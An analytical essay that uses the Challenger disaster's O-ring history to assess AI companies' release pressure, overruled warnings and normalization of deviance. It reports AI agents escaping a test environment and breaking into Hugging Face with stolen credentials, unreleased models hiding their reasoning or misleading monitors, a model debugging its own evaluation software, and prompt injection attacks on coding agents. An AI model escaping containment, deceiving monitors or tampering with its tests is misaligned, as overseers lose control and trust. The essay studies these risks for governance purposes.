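# The Challenger Disaster as an Argument About AI Safety

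## What the inquiries into the Challenger accident found

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Writers on AI safety and governance cite the accident for four lessons: schedule pressure makes safety checks look like obstacles, managers overrule engineers' warnings, organisations get used to faults that have not yet caused harm, and official risk figures can be badly wrong.

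Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped launch the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. President Reagan set up the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman. It reported in June 1986 that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster because the joint's rubber seals failed.

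### The joint and its seals

Crews at the launch site stacked each motor from segments. The rim of the upper segment, called the tang, slid into a U-shaped channel, called the clevis, on the segment below. Two O-rings, rubber seals a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sat in grooves around the joint, with heat-resistant putty between them and the burning propellant. At ignition, the gas was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air trapped ahead of it. The air would force the primary O-ring into the narrow gap between tang and clevis and seal it. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

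The seal had to form quickly because the gap was widening. When engineers pressurised a case with water in 1977, the tang and clevis bent apart, although Thiokol had expected motor pressure to squeeze the joint shut. This "joint rotation" was complete about 600 milliseconds after ignition, by which time the gap at the primary O-ring could have grown by 0.029 inches. A compressed O-ring has to spring back to follow the metal, and the Commission estimated that it does so five times more slowly at 30°F than at 75°F. Thiokol's bench tests had shown a similar effect by June 1985. At 100°F the O-ring stayed in contact as the metal drew away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

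The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F, fifteen degrees colder than at the next coldest launch. The Commission estimated that the coldest point of the joint that failed was at 28°F, give or take five degrees. Smoke puffed from that joint within a second of ignition, and flame was visible at about 58 seconds. The Commission called the joint's design unacceptably sensitive to temperature and to other factors, including the fit of the segments, the effects of reusing them and the behaviour of the putty.

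### How erosion became an accepted risk

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had designed for hot gas to touch the O-rings, so any erosion was a departure from the standard. Some of Marshall's engineers distrusted the joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1979 memorandum, Marshall's solid motor branch called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable", and the Commission could find no reply to it. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. No one reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.

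In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint from "Criticality 1R", meaning that a backup existed, to "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew. Programme rules required redundancy, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the secondary O-ring would work in all but the worst combination of dimensions, although the official list of critical items contained no such qualification.

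Thiokol and Marshall then replaced the original standard with calculated limits. After a flight in February 1984 returned with O-ring erosion, they relied on an analysis that put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and on a laboratory test in which an O-ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, a margin of about five per cent. On this basis, the top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

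One safety check, the leak test, was probably adding to the damage. Engineers had raised the test's air pressure, eventually to 200 pounds per square inch, to make sure putty was not masking a bad seal. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the O-ring. Inspectors had found one damaged field joint (a joint assembled at the launch site) in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of all missions had one. Witnesses from both organisations said they had understood that the higher test pressure was connected to the damage.

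In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest of any flight so far. Soot got past the primary O-ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary one. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Reviewers at Marshall saw an 18-page briefing on the problem, while headquarters got a single chart with no mention of temperature.

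On a flight in April 1985, the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly double the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until someone had resolved or explained the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row, reasoning that the stronger leak test would now catch an O-ring that could not seal. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice-president that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. In August, headquarters received a detailed history of the erosion and the conclusion that it was safe to keep flying.

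Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the acceptance of rising risk to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn seems to justify taking another. The Commission adopted his point, finding that NASA and Thiokol accepted the risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that temperatures were forecast to be far below those of any previous launch. They raised their concern in a first call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood them to be recommending a delay and wanted to alert Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had only raised questions that needed looking into, and later told the Commission that he had made the decision not to take the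 matter higher.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that a cold, hard O-ring would take longer to seal, perhaps so long that the secondary O-ring could no longer back it up. Someone asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that soot had got past the seals on a flight in October 1985 at 75°F, which seemed to count against temperature as the cause. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who headed Thiokol's booster programmes, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice.

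Mulloy replied that the data did not change the existing rationale for flying the boosters. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy also reportedly asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. By his own account, he was objecting to a new launch rule being introduced on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one, and he doubted that anyone in Utah had heard the remark about April.

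Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both engineers gave up when they saw they were not persuading them. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. They argued that an O-ring could erode three times as much as the worst case yet seen and still seal, and that the secondary O-ring would be in position if the primary failed. Marshall had officially stopped counting on that backup in 1982.

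At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. Later that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior launch officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

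The burden of proof reversed that evening. In earlier reviews Thiokol had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready, but this time, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal. Because the data were inconclusive, requiring proof of danger allowed the launch to go ahead, when requiring proof of safety would have delayed it. Feynman pressed Boisjoly on how hopeless it had been to try to prove the danger. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so even engineers who were right to warn against the launch could not have proved that a cold joint would fail.

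The evidence for this reversal is the testimony of two men on the losing side of the argument, one of whom had changed his vote. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) later listed the demand that a contractor prove the launch unsafe as one of the Rogers Commission's conclusions. In its four numbered findings on the O-ring decision, the Commission instead concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer".

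### The temperature evidence

The charts that Thiokol sent that night traced the history of O-ring damage and included results from ground tests. The Commission found that the managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damage. Seven earlier flights had damage in a field joint, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and those temperatures alone show no clear pattern. The list omits the flights without damage, all of which were warm. Field-joint damage occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

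These numbers are small, but they are hard to attribute to chance. One warm flight lost its boosters at sea, which leaves 23 that engineers could inspect. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven with damage would have been 35 in 8,855, or about one in 250. The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever done the comparison. The Commission named the managers when it criticised the one-sided comparison, but both organisations, including their engineers, had failed to do the missing analysis.

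The figures cover field joints only. The Commission's flight table shows nozzle-joint damage on many warm flights, so a count of every kind of O-ring trouble would look much less striking. A different chapter of the report sorts launches by air temperature and lists damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on every launch below that. The damage fell well short of failure, since no field joint had yet leaked to the outside. Mulloy could point to a ground firing at 40°F without O-ring damage and to two gas tests in which an O-ring worked at 30°F, although the gas tests did not use a real joint, and technicians had smoothed the putty by hand before the ground firings. Boisjoly was right that temperature mattered and had a sound physical reason for thinking so, but he did not have the comparison that would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight.

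### Calculated risk or sincere mistake

On one reading, managers knew the joint was dangerous and put the schedule ahead of safety. NASA was struggling to meet an ambitious flight rate, and Thiokol was trying to keep a customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. Some testimony favours the much harsher charge, that they knew. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the Commission that he had proposed closing the erosion problem in the tracking system, before anyone had fixed it, "because I was asked to do it."

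The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the archives and reached a different explanation in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. On her account, competent people followed the rules and sincerely thought the launch acceptable. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two shuttle disasters, she calls the underlying process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. The shuttle was experimental and every mission brought back anomalies, so one more did not stand out. The warnings were also hard to read at the time. A flight with O-ring damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that the last fix had worked. Some events looked like one-offs, and Thiokol attributed the January 1985 damage to the worst temperature change in Florida's history.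 Others recurred so often that they came to look like ordinary performance.

Her second concept, structural secrecy, is the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their analysis, and each level built on the conclusion it received from the level below. The 18 pages that became one chart are a fair example.

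The best evidence for Vaughan's view is that NASA stopped flying when it found faults it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. An agency that simply ranked schedule above safety would not have done so. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's objection also fits her account. Production pressure still matters in that account, but it acts earlier and less visibly, by shaping which problems seem to deserve a delay.

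Vaughan's account fits other parts of the record less well. She writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, yet the head of the astronaut office called it a secret, and NASA's former administrator said he had had no specific concerns about the joint. Her claim about rule-following also needs qualifying. Mulloy insisted that the O-ring question belonged at his level and had broken no launch rule, but NASA's procedures required launch constraints to be reported to the programme manager, and the O-ring constraint was not. Several Thiokol engineers had also never come to see the erosion as normal, including Robert Ebeling, who opened a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!"

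NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the wing. Foam had been coming loose for years on flights that returned safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", and found that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern over unexpected behaviour had all returned since Challenger. *History As Cause* (2003), the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, extends responsibility to the White House and Congress, whose decisions had constrained NASA throughout the shuttle programme.

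Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote that chapter, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. The recurrence is better evidence. After 1986 the managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other posts or retired early, and NASA rewrote its procedures, yet a similar slide happened with different people and a different part. That counts against any explanation that rests only on the character of a few managers. The recurrence is a weaker test of the Rogers Commission's remedies, because NASA never carried out one of the most important. The new headquarters safety office did not get the direct authority over safety that the Commission had recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centers still got their money from the programmes they oversaw.

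## Testimony about release pressure and overruled warnings

AI writers who cite Challenger disagree about whether competition contributed to the accident. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use it in *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of their survey of catastrophic AI risks, to argue that disasters can happen even without competitive pressure. They point out that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by January 1986, yet the shuttle was still lost through poor judgment and too few precautions. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It argues that schedule pressure drove the launch decision, and that competition among AI companies sets the pace of model releases in much the same way.

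### NASA's schedule and its competitors

NASA was under schedule pressure. According to the Rogers Commission, one early plan called for a shuttle flight every week, and in 1985, when NASA flew nine missions, it was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. The Commission thought even that year's rate had strained the system, and doubted NASA could have flown the 15 missions planned for 1986. Spare parts were so short that technicians took them from one orbiter to get another ready. The Commission traced the "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate" to the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher.

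Some of the pressure was commercial. NASA charged companies and foreign governments to launch their satellites, and it needed many flights to bring down the cost of each one. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for communications satellites until August 1986, when President Reagan took the shuttle out of the commercial launch business. Hendrycks and his co-authors are therefore wrong to write of an "absence of competitive pressure", even though the race to the Moon was over.

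It is much harder to show that this competitor affected the decision of 27 January. Challenger's main cargo was a relay satellite for NASA's own communications, so a day's delay would not have sent a customer to Ariane. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, most recently because of a jammed hatch bolt and high crosswinds. The nearest hard deadlines were scientific, since two planetary probes had to leave within a short period in May. The clearest commercial motive in the record is Thiokol's wish to please NASA, which reflects a supplier's fear of losing its customer rather than a race between rivals.

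Later in the same chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues give an account that fits the evidence better, describing a "launch culture" in which keeping up the pace of launches overtook safety. An organisation's own promises and budgets can produce that culture, so an agreement among AI companies to stop racing might remove only one source of release pressure. Challenger is weak evidence for the LessWrong author's point about competition, though the point may well be true of AI companies, whose customers can switch to a rival's model far more easily than a satellite owner could change rockets.

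### Companies that test their own models

Most of the LessWrong essay is instead about who does the testing. Its author writes that in the Apollo programme, the contractor that built a system was never the only judge of whether it worked, and review boards could stop the work. After a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA halted crewed flights for twenty months and redesigned the capsule.

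The author contrasts this with Anthropic's conduct in February 2026. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, and called this "a risk we are actively monitoring". According to the author, nobody independently checked the affected software, and no AI company has a rule for when a model may help build its own tests.

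The author also complains that outside evaluators usually get days with a new model and that the gap between releases has shrunk to weeks. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4, the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, before it trained models that needed ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 to a model in May 2025 but, according to the essay, still had not defined ASL-4 in April 2026.

The author compares this to the O-rings. In both cases the organisation knew of the risk, wrote it down and came to treat it as an acceptable part of operating. The burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to wait, and each success without a catastrophe made the next attempt feel safer.

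The parallel is loose in one respect, because O-ring erosion was physical damage that inspectors kept finding, whereas the debugging was a gap in procedure that had caused no known harm. Thiokol's calculation of how much erosion its own joint could survive is a closer match, since there too the party under examination helped to set the test. The NASA safety offices, which were funded by the programmes they oversaw, are also a closer match. The AI case carries a further risk that the shuttle did not, because a model might tamper with the instruments used to test it and an O-ring could not. These comparisons support the author's worry about independence.

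The essay does not support its claim about overruled warnings. The author compares Thiokol's engineers to safety researchers whose concerns appear in Anthropic's system cards before the company releases the model anyway. But publishing a concern is different from rejecting a recommendation, and the essay names no researcher who recommended against a release.

The essay also oversimplifies the history of Apollo. In 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon before the first crewed test of the lunar module, because the module was late and the Soviet Union seemed close to a lunar flight. This contradicts the author's claim that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule. The Soviets flew no cosmonauts for eighteen months after Soyuz 1 killed its pilot in April 1967, though the essay describes them as simply pressing on after their failures.

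The essay's proposals do not depend on that history. A separate team would check any part of an evaluation that the model under test had helped to build, and an independent body would have the power to halt progress to the next capability level. Outside evaluators would get at least sixty business days, three times the minimum that the essay attributes to the European Union's code of practice.

### What insiders have reported

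At Thiokol, named engineers recommended against a particular launch and gave a physical reason and a temperature limit, but their managers reversed the recommendation the same evening. This case is a useful standard for assessing statements by people inside AI companies. In the coverage cited here, those people do not mention Challenger themselves, and hardly any of what they describe fits this pattern.

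The best-known complaints from 2024 concern OpenAI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its Superalignment team, both left in May of that year. The team researched ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He wanted OpenAI to devote far more of its effort to preparing for its next generations of models. His complaint was about priorities and resources, and he did not describe trying to stop a release.

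Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Skipping a review is arguably worse than hearing an objection and rejecting it, but no one in this episode argued against the test and was overruled, as Boisjoly was before the Challenger launch.

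That September, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour. He also said that for long periods hundreds of its engineers could have got past access controls and stolen its most advanced models. His security claim is specific enough to check, unlike his general claim about speed.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His criticism applies to both companies as a whole and to the strategy of building such systems at all.

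David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. His testimony about release pressure carries more weight because of the job he held. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it falls short of the care he thinks necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he proposes borrowing the layers of backup and slow planning that nuclear power plants use to keep one human mistake from becoming a disaster.

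OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's account is good evidence that a well-placed employee felt production pressure across many releases. He also cites OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during a test, but that happened before any release, and he does not describe anyone overruling a warning about it.

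Much of this argument stems from an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

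ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes their dispute with the company. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers said in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not give more detail.

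Neither account involves an objection to a release. If the researchers are right, the closer parallel is with what happened after the accident, when Thiokol reassigned Boisjoly and McDonald following their testimony and the Commission's chairman publicly rebuked the company. If OpenAI is right, this is an ordinary disciplinary case. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and with whom. The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged others from speaking, and that could be true under either account, because colleagues may not know the reason for the dismissals.

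### Doubts about models that nobody has released

The broadest report of internal doubt came in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Researchers with direct knowledge of the matter feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

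This is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because it comes from multiple sources, although they are anonymous and Mills does not say what share of staff agree with them. It is weak evidence of overruled warnings, because at the time of the report the companies had not released the models in question and so had not overruled the doubters.

Both companies said they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This complicates the comparison with Challenger, where the danger began at ignition and a decision not to launch would have kept the crew safe that day. An AI model can do damage before its release, as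 the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Even if a company holds back every doubtful release, its most dangerous decision may have come months earlier, when it trained the model or connected it to the internet.

There is also evidence of companies stopping. In August, *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) described OpenAI as slowing its work on frontier models because of safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of Astra around the beginning of October after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The halt was temporary, as a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra,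 was in public use by November.

These pauses show that AI companies do not always put the schedule first. Neither did NASA, which stopped flying over a cracked fuel duct yet launched Challenger with a joint that its contractor's engineers distrusted. A company that stops for a failed test or a public break-in is responding to a problem it recognises. Warnings that managers find inconclusive are a harder case, and little is publicly known about how AI companies handle them.

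Mulloy and his colleagues maintained in 1986 that the boosters were safe to fly. By contrast, Altman has said that it is a good time to slow down, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Structural secrecy, in which bad news fails to reach the people who decide, cannot be the main explanation when those people announce the bad news themselves.

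### The cost of heeding every warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, raised a general objection to lessons from Challenger in *Hindsight bias* (2007), long before any of these events. He acknowledges that there were warning signs about the O-rings, but argues that NASA did not know beforehand which warning would matter, so to prevent the accident it would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious. That would have cost far more than fixing one joint, and people who know the outcome tend to overlook the difference.

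He cites an experiment on the strength of hindsight bias by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995). They asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge that might cause a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 per cent called the city negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference, as 56 per cent still found negligence.

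To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose a programme flies 20 missions in two years, and before each one its engineers raise five warnings that look as serious as the one about the O-rings. Resolving each warning costs $10 million and delays the programme by a week. In hindsight, people see only the $10 million needed to resolve the O-ring warning. Acting on all 100 warnings would cost $1 billion and, if the delays run one after another, nearly double the length of the programme.

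The expensive policy may still be the right one. If a lost shuttle costs $3 billion, leaving aside the lives, and one warning in 100 would be fatal if ignored, the programme spends $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $3 billion. If only one in 1,000 would be fatal, the expected loss falls to $300 million and the policy costs more than it saves. In hindsight, people overlook both the cost of the policy and the rate of false alarms, which determines whether the policy is worth that cost.

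But managers can distinguish among the 100 warnings. Suppose the engineers formally recommend against launching in two of the cases. Acting on those two warnings costs $20 million and causes two weeks of delay, and it prevents the accident if one of them is about the fault that would cause it.

Thiokol's engineers made that kind of recommendation about a single launch. It stood out before anyone knew the outcome, since Hardy said during the teleconference that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Accepting it would also have caused little disruption in the short run, since the proposed temperature limit would not have delayed any earlier flight. Mulloy worried that the same limit might delay later launches every winter.

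Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger when applied to criticism of NASA's decisions in 1985, when it kept flying with known erosion. Grounding the fleet that summer would have been expensive, and the joint was one entry on a long list of critical items. Critics of those decisions need to defend a general rule, such as stopping whenever a part behaves in a way its designers never intended, and accept the consequences of applying it to the whole shuttle. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky credited Feynman with trying to describe a general policy that would catch every problem as serious as this one seemed at the time.

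The same division applies to the testimony from AI companies. A complaint that a company is moving too fast does not identify which release to hold back, so acting on it means slowing everything. Robinson openly accepts that consequence in calling for the standards of a nuclear plant. An objection like the Thiokol engineers' would be far less disruptive to heed, but the public cannot judge whether companies heed such objections unless someone discloses what staff object to before a release and what managers do in response.

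### Who should raise the objection

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, drew a lesson about organisation from the shuttle accidents. His essay *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* appeared in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced it would break up the Superalignment team and move at least some of its staff to other groups. Ball suspected this was a healthy change. He argues that an organisation doing high-stakes engineering is usually safer if it does not rely solely on a separate safety team. Such a team can become an internal police force, and the engineers and managers who build the product start to discount its warnings.

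He gives Challenger and Columbia as examples. According to him, investigators found that safety-focused teams had raised concerns about the O-rings and the foam, and that others ignored them partly because the organisations treated safety as "a discrete box to be checked". He adds that all these accidents had complex causes and that some central oversight of safety is essential.

The Challenger record does not fit this description. The people who objected to the launch were engineers at the company that made the product, and NASA's safety staff hardly appear in the record. The Commission titled its chapter about them "The Silent Safety Program" and noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. It recommended a stronger safety office with direct authority, nearly the opposite of Ball's advice.

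Part of his argument still holds after the correction. Boisjoly understood the danger because he worked on the joint every day, and a remote safety office might never have seen it. Companies therefore have good reason to want safety expertise inside the teams that build their models. But working on the joint did not give Boisjoly the power to stop the launch, and the managers who overruled him belonged to the same engineering organisation. Placing safety staff in product teams makes it more likely that someone notices a problem, but it does not determine whose objection can delay a release.

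Ball also grants that the Superalignment team was working on core research. This further weakens the comparison, because breaking up a research group may slow the search for ways to control future models, and neither shuttle accident offers much insight into that problem. Ball can still imagine the team's leader coming to believe that the whole company should answer to him.

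## Incident and policy records: when misbehaviour becomes accepted

In Vaughan's account of Challenger, people gradually stopped applying a standard, without anyone needing to act in bad faith. Security researcher Johann Rehberger describes the same process at AI companies in his December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He focuses on agents, AI systems that run code, browse the web or send messages on a user's behalf. He argues that language models do not follow instructions reliably, yet companies let their output trigger consequential actions and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time".

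The risk is greatest when someone tries to mislead the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Rehberger thinks companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

Rehberger uses Vaughan's term a little loosely. NASA departed from its own design standard, which allowed no hot gas to touch the O-rings, whereas Rehberger's standard is a general principle of computer security that software should not act on untrusted input. A company that never applied this principle to its agents has not drifted away from it, though its users may be at just as much risk.

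### A forecast of an AI Challenger

The programmer Simon Willison endorsed the essay that month in his post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), writing that it addressed his own worry that nobody would care about prompt injection until an attack did real economic harm. In January, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026), he forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He included himself among the people at fault, since he gave agents almost unlimited access to his computer and felt reassured each time they did not wipe it. The worst case he described was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims publish. He admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that none had come.

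In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode an automated check takes over most of the user's job of approving the agent's actions. Anthropic had test results to support the change, although removing a human check sounds like what Rehberger warned about. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6 per cent refused a clearly dangerous command planted among the requests for approval, while auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of such commands. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic also made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

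Willison accepted that auto mode was safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection, and described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted any such check could stop. His caution is reasonable, because even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent, and real attackers can keep inventing new methods. Still, a company that measures a safeguard before relaxing it does more than rely on past luck.

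The forecast had not come true by mid-November, when Willison recorded a podcast with a chapter titled "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". This does not refute Rehberger, because the shuttle also flew 24 times before the accident. But a warning that is repeated every six months and keeps failing should become somewhat less credible, unless the forecaster can say how many years without a disaster would count against it.

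A "Challenger disaster" can also mean a shock large enough to force reform, since the accident grounded the shuttle for more than two years. Which AI accident would have that effect is hard to predict. The Therac-25, a radiation machine with faulty software, killed or seriously injured six patients in the 1980s, and its failures led to international standards for medical software. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators approved no new plant for construction until 2012. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody, but it led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

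### Four ways to drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. It argues that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those procedures. It draws four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrates them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

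The first mechanism is production pressure, which Barkett and colleagues attribute to competition among a handful of AI companies and rivalry between the United States and China. Both make a safety test that could delay a release look like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues also say that the burden of proof has moved to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA, but their evidence for this is thin. Three of the four works they cite date from between 2014 and 2018, before today's chatbots existed, and are mostly about how a race might unfold, so they cannot show who bore the burden of proof at a release meeting in 2026.

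The second is false assurance from prior success. A model passes its tests, the company releases it, nothing terrible happens, and everyone gains confidence in both the model and the tests. Each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model. The logic is sound, and Barkett and colleagues cite research showing that models can do well on benchmarks while behaving in ways the benchmarks were not built to detect. They also cite the Hugging Face incident, which shows that containment failed but not that past success had made anyone complacent.

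They rely on the separation of safety teams, product teams and executives, and on the public resignations of safety researchers, as evidence of structural secrecy. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so information in the plant never reached the people who could have used it. The resignations are weaker evidence of this problem, because someone who leaves because executives chose products over safety is usually complaining that the executives heard the concern and decided otherwise.

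Barkett and colleagues consider the loss of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on behalf of the regulator, and AI companies likewise write, run and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, since AI companies never had a strong regulator to lose. But Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, does describe a decline in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. He said outside evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get as little as five days.

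### What OpenAI did about its agents

The 2026 incidents allow a more direct check of whether normalization is under way. After a company's systems break one of its standards, a company that is normalizing misbehaviour would relax the standard or stop enforcing it, while one that is learning would repair the fault, stop work where necessary and tell others.

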